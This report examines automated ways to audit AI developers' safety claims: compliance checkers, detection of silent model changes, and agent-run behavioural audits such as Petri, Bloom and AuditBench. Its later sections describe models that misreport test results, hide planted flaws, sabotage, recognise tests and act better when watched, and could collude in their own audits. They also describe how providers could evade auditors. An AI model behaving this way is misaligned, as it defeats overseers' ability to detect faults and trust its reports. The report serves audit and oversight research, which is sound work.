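Many compliance tools for the AI Act do not connect to the system they assess. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) found 45 compliance tools and selected 12 for detailed study. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed technical material such as a model's test results or documentation. The researchers completed all eight questionnaires for each of six imaginary AI systems, including a CV-screening tool and a spam filter, and analysed the 48 resulting reports.

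Tao and colleagues report that the tools oversimplified the law, accepted answers without checking them, and gave inconsistent and irreproducible results. The tools' reports often gave a risk label without establishing the company's legal role, and many recommendations merely restated the law. The tools covered risk categories more reliably than duties on robustness and cybersecurity. The researchers conclude that current checkers are useful only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance. This matters because one of the tools had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

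ComplianceAtlas also relies on questionnaire answers, with 41 items on nine AI systems. Such a tool can help a company find out which duties apply to it, and better questions would make the results more consistent, but no set of questions would let it find an implementation gap.

Suppose two developers both answer yes to "Does your biology filter cover all traffic?" The first is right, but the second has overlooked traffic through a partner's cloud service. A consistent tool that receives only these answers must give both developers the same result. To tell them apart, it needs evidence from the systems themselves, such as the result of a test request sent through the partner's service. Checking the model report isn't enough, because the report may repeat the mistake. A tool that compares documents can find contradictions between them, but it can't determine which document is right.

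A developer can also answer honestly and be wrong. An Anthropic employee who didn't know about the gap on the feedback platforms would have done so. An automated audit therefore has to include at least one observation that doesn't depend on what the developer believes about its own system.

### Whether cheaper compliance should change when rules apply

The legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier argue that AI can lower the cost of compliance by automating much of the work, and that this should influence when rules take effect. Legislators often hesitate to regulate a new technology before its risks are clear because the paperwork could burden companies, especially small ones. In their view, a legislature could pass a safety law now and have it take effect once software can handle most of the compliance work.

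The chatbot trial offers some support, since software cut the audit from 72 hours to 18. It also suggests a limit, because the audit would still take 14 hours if software did everything except the human review. Automation makes it cheaper to prove that a safeguard works, but does little to reduce the cost of the safeguard itself, such as the computing power needed to run a filter on every request.

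The main objection is that models may become dangerous before compliance becomes cheap, so a law that takes effect only once compliance is cheap could arrive after the harm. O'Keefe and Frazier could reply that the two are linked, because AI systems able to do advanced biology should also be able to gather audit evidence. But gathering evidence also depends on access to logs, complete lists of surfaces and common formats, which a more capable model doesn't supply by itself. Developers control most of these, so a developer that wanted to delay a law could leave its records in a form that software can't read.

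The objection is weaker if different checks can start at different times. FedRAMP already requires some cloud providers to check their machines every three or seven days, so cost is a poor reason to postpone similar checks of filter settings, access lists and network isolation. Testing refusals and new attacks still requires expensive human judgement, and the case for delaying those tests has to be weighed against the harm an untested safeguard could allow.

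## Detecting unannounced changes to a model in service

FedRAMP's automated checks read a provider's own settings, which most outsiders cannot see, but a customer or researcher can send a model the same request every hour and compare the answers. Since late 2025, researchers have been able to detect very small changes this way for a few dollars a year or less. An alarm from such a test suggests that the service has changed. It doesn't show what changed or whether the model has become less safe.

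### How a model changes behind its name

Software that uses a model through an API specifies the model by name, and the provider decides which system handles requests to that name. The service can change through configuration drift, such as a relaxed filter or a new routing rule. The provider can also install new weights, change the default settings or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The name and the model report can stay the same through all of these changes.

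*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) traces ten releases that DeepSeek served under one name, deepseek-chat, over nineteen months. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) notes that Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Since 8 October, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in a changelog, but the answers do not mention it.

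Some unannounced changes are accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure faults that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Three times that year, xAI's Grok ran on the social network X with a modified system prompt, which xAI blamed on rogue employees or a bad update. Brundage and colleagues want an audit conclusion to lapse after a material change, which works only if someone notices the change.

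### Log-probability tracking

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. A log probability is the natural logarithm of that probability, so 50 per cent becomes −0.69 and 10 per cent becomes −2.30. Some providers return the log probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens along with the answer. Further training usually shifts these log probabilities slightly, even if the visible answer stays the same.

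They also vary between identical requests. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, therefore compare averages:

1. The program sends a fixed prompt, the single letter "x", and asks for one token in reply.
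2. It records the log probabilities that come back, and repeats the request several times.
3. It does the same on a later date.
4. If a token appears in some replies but not in others, the program fills each gap with the lowest log probability in that reply, because the true value can't be higher.
5. It averages each token's log probability on each date and calculates how far apart the two sets of averages are.

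The test statistic is:

S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) ÷ n

Here n is the number of different tokens, and a and b are a token's averages on the first and second dates. To test whether S is larger than noise would produce, the program divides all the readings into two groups at random and recalculates S, many times over. The p-value is the share of these random divisions that give an S at least as large as the original. A small p-value means that noise alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

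Suppose an auditor takes four readings on 1 March and four on 8 March, and the provider returns the same three tokens each time:

| Token | Readings on 1 March | Average | Readings on 8 March | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.50, −0.52, −0.49, −0.51 | −0.505 | −0.60, −0.62, −0.61, −0.59 | −0.605 | 0.10 |
| B | −1.20, −1.18, −1.22, −1.20 | −1.20 | −1.05, −1.03, −1.06, −1.06 | −1.05 | 0.15 |
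| C | −2.40, −2.38, −2.41, −2.41 | −2.40 | −2.34, −2.36, −2.35, −2.35 | −2.35 | 0.05 |

S is the average of the three differences, 0.10. There are 70 ways to divide eight readings into two groups of four. Only two of them keep the readings from each date together, the real division and the same division with the groups swapped, and both give 0.10. The other 68 mix readings from the two dates and give about 0.05 or less. The p-value is therefore 2 ÷ 70, or about 0.03, so an auditor who accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm concludes that something has changed. Token A's probability has fallen from about 60 to 55 per cent, but it is still the most likely token, so a person reading the answers would probably not notice the change.

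### The smallest change detected

To measure how sensitive the method is, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies get further training on 1 to 512 example conversations. Others have random noise added to their weights, or lose between about 0.1 per cent and all of them. They applied TinyChange to five open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights each.

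The table compares log-probability tracking with two earlier methods. One repeatedly asks the model the same 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the share of correct answers. The other, model equality testing, compares the wording of longer answers to 25 prompts. Each score is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

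| Method | Average score | Smallest share of removed weights it reliably detected | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a single step of further training on one conversation. On average, it scored only slightly better than the algebra questions, and the margins of error overlap, so its clearest advantages are its lower cost and its sensitivity to the smallest changes. All three methods struggled with LoRA, a less resource-intensive kind of training that adjusts a model through small added matrices. In one model, a single LoRA step changed the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step did.

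The costs are for reading each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Taking ten new readings every hour would raise the cost of log-probability tracking to about $1.40 a year, so a developer could afford to run it on every surface.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints, each an address where one provider serves one model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models, whose users might expect to get exactly the published weights. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers didn't reply and two others declined to give details, though one of them, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Without a confirmed list of changes, nobody knows how many of the 37 were real or how many others the monitor missed.

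The field monitor was also much less sensitive than the laboratory test. It raised an alarm only when S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The change in the worked example would have had to be ten times larger to trigger an alarm. The strict threshold was reasonable, because an hourly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce about 440 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed. The claim about a single training step therefore applies to controlled tests, and an auditor shouldn't expect the same sensitivity from a live monitor.

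### Tests that need only the answers

Only 164 of the 710 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, an auditor has to detect changes from the output text.

Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a feature had the same distribution in two sets of texts. Testing many features raises the risk of a false alarm. An auditor who tests 20 independent features at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of at least one. A standard correction divides the level by the number of features, which here gives 0.25 per cent for each. The method could distinguish one model from another, but two different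 models differ far more than a model and a slightly adjusted version of it.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried to detect quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. Classifiers trained to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copy were right about half the time, no better than guessing. In earlier work, similar classifiers had told different models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy. Asking a model what it is didn't help either, because the models gave only a family name and a developer, and the system prompt could often make them claim to be something else. Model equality testing failed when only one answer in five came from the quantized copy.

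B3IT, a text-only method from Chauvin and colleagues, does much better by choosing prompts for which two tokens are tied as the model's likeliest answer. It sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to its minimum. For most prompts the model then always gives its likeliest token, so a small change in the probabilities has no visible effect. When two tokens are tied, the answer varies randomly between them, and almost any change to the weights breaks the tie.

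The researchers express this as a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the effect of a small change with the randomness of the answers. As the temperature approaches zero, the ratio falls to zero for a prompt with a single most likely token and grows without limit for a prompt where tokens tie for most likely. Exact ties should be extremely rare in theory, but the researchers think rounding and server noise make them common enough to find in practice.

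To find tied prompts, the program sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. It records 50 answers to each of five such prompts as a reference, and later collects three more answers to each. If a prompt still has an even tie between two tokens, its three new answers will match each other a quarter of the time. If all five ties remain, this will happen for all five prompts at once in only about one check in 1,000, but after a change that breaks all five ties, it will happen in every check.

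On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with a full check every hour. The nearest text-only competitor scored 0.88 and cost $67 a year. In a field trial that checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days, B3IT found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected one Mistral model to another.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. The researchers found tied prompts on 78 per cent of the 131 endpoints they searched, a sample that left out the more expensive models. It also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the program couldn't see the first token.

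All these detectors can also react to harmless differences, such as new hardware. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether a provider secretly answers some requests with a different model. Its test must not mistake legitimate differences in how providers run the same model for substitution, and it may flag an honest endpoint at most 10 per cent of the time. At that rate, a daily check could produce about 36 false alarms a year per endpoint, so such a test is better for following up a suspicion than for constant monitoring.

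### What providers disclose about changes

Outsiders would need these tests less if providers announced every important change and linked it to their safety results. Abraham and Bucknall checked whether nine companies that offer their own models through an API do so. Their scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics including version names, changelogs, retirement of old models, safety evaluations and reproducibility. One person scored the companies using public documents, archived pages and ordinary API access, and a co-author checked the scores against more than 270 pieces of evidence.

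| Provider | Points | Share of applicable points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI | 15 | 41% |
| Mistral | 15 | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

Cohere and AI21 had fewer points available because the questions about chatbots didn't apply to them. Only four criteria applied to the seven hosting services, which run other companies' models. Six of these services met three criteria, and Fireworks AI met two.

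More important than the totals, all nine companies scored zero on giving outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering through the API is the one in the safety report. Seven of them publish numerical safety results. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, for example, covers "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which dated version produced the results. Only Anthropic names the exact version it tested, but some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

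Eight companies keep a changelog, but only two use it to flag changes that affect safety. None of the seven with a chatbot discloses which exact version the chatbot is running. The scorecard measures only what outsiders can verify, so a low score isn't evidence of misconduct. No second person scored the companies independently, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Better disclosure appears technically possible. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model. The hosting service Replicate identifies each version by a hash and keeps old versions available, so an auditor can record the hash and return to the same version later. The auditor would still rely on Replicate to report the hash honestly.

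Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers:

| Trigger | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large change in test scores or refusals, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large fixed set of prompts move past a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to a filter, system prompt, routing rule or tool | Disclose it within a fixed time |

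The numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a provider could tune its model to a known set of prompts. The component trigger would be the most useful for finding implementation gaps because it applies whenever an engineer changes a filter, whether or not anyone has measured the effect. But it depends on honest records, which an auditor could check by comparing them with alarms from a change detector and asking the provider about any alarm that has no matching entry.

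Six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking, either directly or through bans on developing competing products. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the test so that the provider can't prepare for it.

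### Version drift and product drift

Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit result can stop describing a model. In version drift, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider changes how it serves that model, for example with a new default setting or a filter like the new one Anthropic applied to Fable 5. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind the name, as when Google redirected Gemini 3.7 to 3.8.

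Facchini's evidence comes from a bias audit in which models decided how much to invest in fictional start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. The audit comprised 248,400 requests, made in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026. After a year, only one of the four original models, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under its old name.

That model had favoured founders from elite universities by about €17,000 on average, and a year later the gap was about €13,000. In a joint test of nine such effects, the two years differed by an amount that would arise by chance only about once in 200 times. No single effect passed the strictest test, so the evidence supports a change in the overall pattern. Facchini detected no change in the same model over the five weeks from September to October 2026.

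DeepSeek's newer model shows how an old measurement can mislead. Among founders who received funding, the elite gap fell from about €30,000 with the earlier model to about €9,000 with the newer one. But the gap in the share of founders who received any money rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who measured only the amounts paid to funded founders would have reported an improvement. A safety audit could mislead in the same way if it counted a model's refusals but didn't measure how much useful information remained in its partial answers.

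Facchini recommends recording exactly what the auditor tested. Each answer should come with the model name the auditor requested, the model the provider says it used, and a fingerprint of the system. The auditor should also keep the full prompt, its hash and the scoring rules. A provider's notice of retirement or redirection should trigger a new audit.

The study shows the value of these records. Its 2025 prompt file is identical to the 2026 file, which rules out a change in the prompts. But the 2025 records don't include the name of the model that answered, so Facchini can't tell whether the difference came from version drift or product drift.

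Even complete records would leave some changes unexplained. Claude Fable 5.1 favoured elite founders more strongly in October than in September, although the API reported the same model name. Facchini repeated each model's test only once, so the difference could be noise. Facchini was also the only person to code the 43 passages in the study's review of providers' policies, with help from an AI model. The review could compare promised and actual notice periods in two cases. OpenAI and Mistral had each promised six months' notice before retiring a model and gave three.

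### The access that auditors need

A change in a model's answers may be harmless or even an improvement. New hardware can set off an alarm, and so can an update that makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often. After an alarm, the provider should have to tell the auditor which component changed and when. The auditor also needs access to both the old and new versions, to run the same safety tests on each and see whether the change made the model less safe.

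A change detector may not detect that a misuse filter has failed. For example, a developer could switch off its biology filter without altering the log probabilities for the letter "x". The filter therefore needs its own test requests, and the number needed depends on the block rate the developer claims. Access rules should permit these requests and forbid suspending the accounts that send them.

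Providers can also treat auditors differently from other customers. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could recognise known test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. An hourly prompt of "x" would be easy to recognise. Access rules should therefore let auditors keep their test accounts secret from the provider and change their prompts regularly. Changing prompts has little effect on accuracy, since the shortest and longest prompts in Chauvin and colleagues' tests differed by only about one percentage point. However, auditors need to take reference readings for each new prompt before they can use it to detect a change.

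Hardware offers stronger protection against such evasion. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can prove which software and weights it is running. In a trial by Cai and colleagues with one small model, it reduced the total output of a busy server by less than 3 per cent. An auditor needs verified hashes of the approved weights and software, and has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The proof would also have to cover the filter and the routing rules, or the provider could run the right model without its safeguards.

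Providers have a legitimate reason to withhold log probabilities, because researchers have used them to work out parts of a model's internal design. A rule could require providers to give approved auditors, but not every customer, log probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens in short replies. It should also make providers accept requests for a single token of output. In September 2025 OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which would make log-probability tracking there about twelve times as expensive, though still less than $2 a year. A developer's internal audit team doesn't need such a rule, because the company can read the log probabilities from its servers.

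## AI agents that test a model's behaviour against its published description

Researchers now use AI agents to check whether a model still behaves as its documents describe, which a change detector can't do because it only shows that the model's answers have shifted. An agent puts the model into situations where it might not behave as documented, and another model grades the result. This method tests behaviour that a settings check can't, such as refusals and honest reporting.

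### From a written claim to a graded transcript

Suppose a model report states that a coding model tells users truthfully which tests it has run. An automated behavioural audit of that claim has five steps:

1. A person turns the claim into a behaviour to look for, in this case saying that a test passed when the model never ran it.
2. A model writes scenarios in which this could happen. In one, a hurried user wants a bug fixed and the testing program keeps crashing.
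3. An auditor model plays the user. It also invents the output of any tool that the tested model calls, so the crashing program exists only as text.
4. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, with reasons.
5. People read the high-scoring transcripts and decide whether the model broke the claim or the judge misread the conversation.

Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic launched in October 2025, works much like this. Anthropic has used it to look for tendencies such as deception in every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. In 2026 Anthropic released a third version and handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that others would see the results as neutral.

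The documentation for version 3, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists more than 170 ready-made scenarios and 38 qualities for the judge to score. Each scenario starts as a short instruction, which the auditor uses to invent the user and the setting. A conversation lasts up to 30 turns, and the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else if the model resists. A full run can therefore involve more than 5,000 turns. It typically takes a few hours and "a non-trivial API spend", so a developer could run it before every release.

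Petri searches widely for problems, while a companion tool called Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) reports using the tool to compare 16 models on four behaviours, including self-preservation and sabotage on instruction. Bloom generated 100 conversations for each test, and the researchers repeated each test three times. They counted a conversation as showing the behaviour if the judge scored it 7 or higher. Designing and running all four comparisons took only a few days. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the version built on Petri's framework comes with 20 ready-made behaviours. It also scores each conversation for realism and for signs that the model knew it was being tested.

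Bloom suits a control register better than Petri because it tests for a specified behaviour, and each entry in the register already specifies one. If 4 of 100 conversations score 7 or higher, the rate for scenarios like these is probably between 2 and 10 per cent. The rate in ordinary use could be far lower, because the scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour. The measured rate is most useful for comparing versions of a model tested with the same settings. Gupta and colleagues advise citing every result with its full configuration, since Bloom writes new scenarios on each run.

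### How often the agents find planted flaws

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults, so researchers plant known flaws in models and check whether auditors find them. Gupta and colleagues gave ten models hidden instructions to behave oddly, then ran Bloom on each one and on the same model without the instructions. Bloom clearly distinguished the two versions in nine of the ten cases. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often.

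Those models were not trained to hide their flaws. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*, using 56 altered copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They chose 14 behaviours, such as secretly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

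The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The researchers didn't tell it which behaviour to look for. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the run as a success if any guess was right. They ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
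|---|---|---|
| None | The agent writes instructions and messages as a user could | 35.5% |
| Petri transcripts | The agent reads summaries of earlier Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software alters the model's internal signals to make it more candid | 22.3% |
| Assisted prefilling | A helper model writes openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | The tested model writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
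| Assisted text completion | The tested model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |

The three most successful tools need more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat account gives. Meridian Labs leaves prefilling off by default in Petri because many frontier models no longer allow it. An outside auditor with only a customer's account may therefore be limited to the methods that found about a third of the flaws.

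Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed models. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest group and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. The hardest models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing it. No tool beat ordinary chat on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group better resembles a frontier model with a hidden fault.

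The Petri result shows that extra evidence can mislead an investigator. With chat alone, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries, it succeeded in only 37, because it asked the model fewer questions of its own and pursued suspicions raised by the summaries, such as self-preservation. But for models that defer to mistaken users, the summaries increased the number of successful runs from 17 to 41. Sheshadri and colleagues used Petri's first version with its default scenarios, which focused mostly on opportunities for serious sabotage.

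Auditing a documented claim should be easier than searching for an unknown behaviour, since the auditor already knows what to look for. Bloom's nine out of ten is probably too optimistic, though, because a model could hide its behaviour or show it only to certain people. One behaviour that Sheshadri and colleagues tested was giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely discovered it through ordinary chat, but user sampling exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models less strongly trained not to confess. The tested model invented users who worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue.

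False alarms have received less attention. Sheshadri and colleagues' scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, so an agent could succeed with nine wrong answers and one right one. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two benign ones. This is encouraging, but an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The researchers also had not trained the saboteurs in concealment. In a critique of such assessments published by Redwood Research, the author was unsure whether current techniques alone would, about a year later, reliably catch a misaligned frontier model.

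### Checking a model against its specification

Some developers publish a behaviour specification, which sets out how their models should act. OpenAI's covers both firm limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and tone, such as expressing empathy. *SpecEval* (2025) describes itself as the first systematic audit of models against their own developers' specifications. For each statement in a specification, one model writes test prompts, the tested model answers them, and a judge model scores how well each answer follows the statement.

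The study focuses on cases where the same model writes the answers and judges them. It calls agreement between the specification, the answers and the developer's own judge "three-way consistency", which is meant as a minimum standard. If a developer's own model finds that its answers break the developer's rules, the developer can't easily blame an outsider's hostile reading. A good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and then approve the result.

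A specification states how the developer intends a model to behave, while a model report describes the model that exists. If a model that should express empathy gives a rude answer, it departs from the specification, but this is an implementation gap only if the developer has presented empathy as a working safeguard. A dangerous answer is more clearly an implementation gap when the model report describes refusal training.

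Vague wording causes problems in model specifications, as it does in safety frameworks. But if careful judges keep disagreeing about whether a model's answers are empathetic enough, the developer learns which sentences of the specification to rewrite. OpenAI updates its specification often, so testers have to record which version they used for each result.

### Errors by the judge

Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of Bloom's judge models with human scores for 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Agreement was best for very high and very low scores, which matters most when people use a score threshold to choose which transcripts to read. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions after studying these two models' mistakes, which put other judges at a disadvantage.

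A judge can also be inconsistent. GPT-5 often gave different scores when it read the same transcript five times, while Claude models almost never did. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate if it overlooks the same kind of deception every time.

Involving other developers in testing a model makes it less likely that a blind spot goes unnoticed because the judge from the model's own developer shares it. For Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditor models from different developers each ran 181 scenarios on every tested model, and judges from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored all the transcripts, producing 1,086 scores per tested model. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Judges from different developers can still make the same mistakes, since they may have learned from much of the same text.

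Human checks can miss those shared mistakes too if people read only what a judge has flagged. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 65 transcripts and found that a judge agreed better with people when it scored one quality at a time instead of all at once. But at least one judge had already flagged each transcript, so the comparison could expose false alarms but not cases that every judge had missed. An audit also needs people to read a random sample of the low-scoring transcripts.

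Even a good judge can raise many false alarms. Suppose a model contradicts a claim in its published description in 10 of 10,000 test conversations. A judge that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others produces about 100 false alarms, so only about one in eleven flagged transcripts contains a real violation. Raising the threshold for flagging gives reviewers fewer transcripts to read but risks missing some of the ten violations.

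The judge sometimes gives no score because it refuses to process harmful material. According to Meridian Labs, Petri has recorded these refusals and kept the transcripts since version 3.0.6. An auditor should count them as unscored, not passed, particularly in tests of biological or chemical misuse, where refusals seem most likely. In contrast, if the model behind Petri's optional realism filter refuses to assess a message, Petri lets the message through.

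A weak auditor model can fail to bring out a model's flaw, so the transcript makes the model look sound to any judge. In one of Gupta and colleagues' tests, the flawed model grew more excitable as a conversation went on. When GPT-5 was the auditor and played the user, the flawed and ordinary models' average scores differed by only about one point, compared with about six with the other auditors. A periodic audit can check for this problem by including a model with a planted flaw in every round. If the auditor model stops finding the flaw, the people running the audit know that the test has failed.

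### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Auditors can look in its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study in which some models voiced suspicion in 17 to 21 per cent of audits, and they treat such figures as a lower bound on how often models recognise a test. Developers also don't always share the reasoning. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers had the full reasoning of three Claude models but not that of GPT-5.

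They estimate the upper bound with a different test, in which the tested model sees two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the one that looks more realistic. The realism win rate is how often the model picks the audit. If audits were indistinguishable from real use, the rate would be about 50 per cent.

To make the test more realistic, Ahlqvist and colleagues have the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises the drafts and picks the one most like real use.

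| Tested model | Realism win rate, standard Petri | With redrafted messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

Even after redrafting, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 spotted the audit more than nine times in ten when asked to choose. More capable models seem to be better at this. In a related experiment with standard Petri, the audits' win rate was 66 per cent against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 but 3 per cent against Claude Opus 4.7. A model that can pick out an audit when asked may not suspect one during an ordinary conversation, so the true level of awareness lies between the two measures.

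Redrafting costs about as much as extending each audit from 30 turns to 235. When the researchers spent a similar sum on extra turns instead, the auditor provoked more misbehaviour, but the conversations looked less realistic. They suggest using extra turns to find as many faults as possible in current models, and redrafting when a model might be behaving well only because it is being tested.

Another remedy is to test the model inside the software it normally runs in. Dish, an add-on for Petri, does this with real coding software, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the model receives the software's own system prompt and tool descriptions, but the auditor still invents most of the tools' results. In Ahlqvist and colleagues' coding tests, Dish raised the win rate from 9 to 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but to no more than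 3 per cent for the four other models. Combining Dish with redrafting gave the best result for every model.

Anthropic had earlier supplied the auditor with real system prompts, tools and code. The average win rate rose from 4.6 to 32.8 per cent in scenarios about reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score. These realistic details helped less when the task itself was implausible. Few users give a model an obvious chance to sabotage a rival company, so a capable model may suspect a test even when the details are realistic.

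Making a test subtler can also weaken it. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote its scenarios and added the realism filter, which together cut the signs of awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3 per cent. But some models then missed the opportunity for misbehaviour because Anthropic had hidden it in routine work. Redrafting also weakens tests, because conversations drift away from the behaviour under test. For GPT-5.5, a score for how closely the audit followed its instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73. A pass is evidence for a particular claim only if the conversation still tests that claim, so the auditor has to check each conversation.

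An artificial test can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused blunt harmful requests in the standard audits, but went along with them more often when the more realistic, redrafted audits hid them in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better in the redrafted audits, partly because the standard ones had provoked it into drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the redrafted ones gave it no reason to take them.

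Redrafting also lets the tested model influence its own audit. To pass, a model could choose messages that it would recognise as a test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but they did not investigate it. They expect such collusion to be detectable in current and near-future models.

Auditors can avoid inventing much of a test by replaying real conversations. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe work at OpenAI in which researchers take the opening of a real conversation, remove identifying details and have a new model write the next reply. The new model shows about as much suspicion that it is being tested as models do in ordinary use. An auditor needs the developer's records of real conversations to do this, and those records contain few examples of rare, dangerous requests.

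### Which gaps a conversation can reveal

Behavioural audits are strongest on safeguards that run but don't work, which comparisons of settings miss. Their value for the other kinds of implementation gap depends on what else the auditor can see:

| Gap | What an auditing agent can show | What needs systems or records |
|---|---|---|
| Never built | Dangerous answers, if no other safeguard stops them | Whether a described filter exists behind a model that refuses anyway |
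| Built on only some surfaces | Different answers on the surfaces it can reach | The complete list of surfaces |
| Weakened over time | A clear rise in violations when the same test runs again | Small changes, their date and who made them |
| Running but ineffective | Requests and situations that defeat the safeguard | Whether the filter read the request and how it scored it |
| Changed without an update to the document | A change in behaviour, if there is one | Which component changed |

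One working safeguard can hide the absence of another. If a model refuses every request in a biology test, the auditor can't tell whether the promised filter is also running. To test the filter separately, the auditor needs a version of the model that answers dangerous requests or access to the filter's records. Conversely, if a developer runs Petri on an unreleased model with no filter attached, the results apply only to the model.

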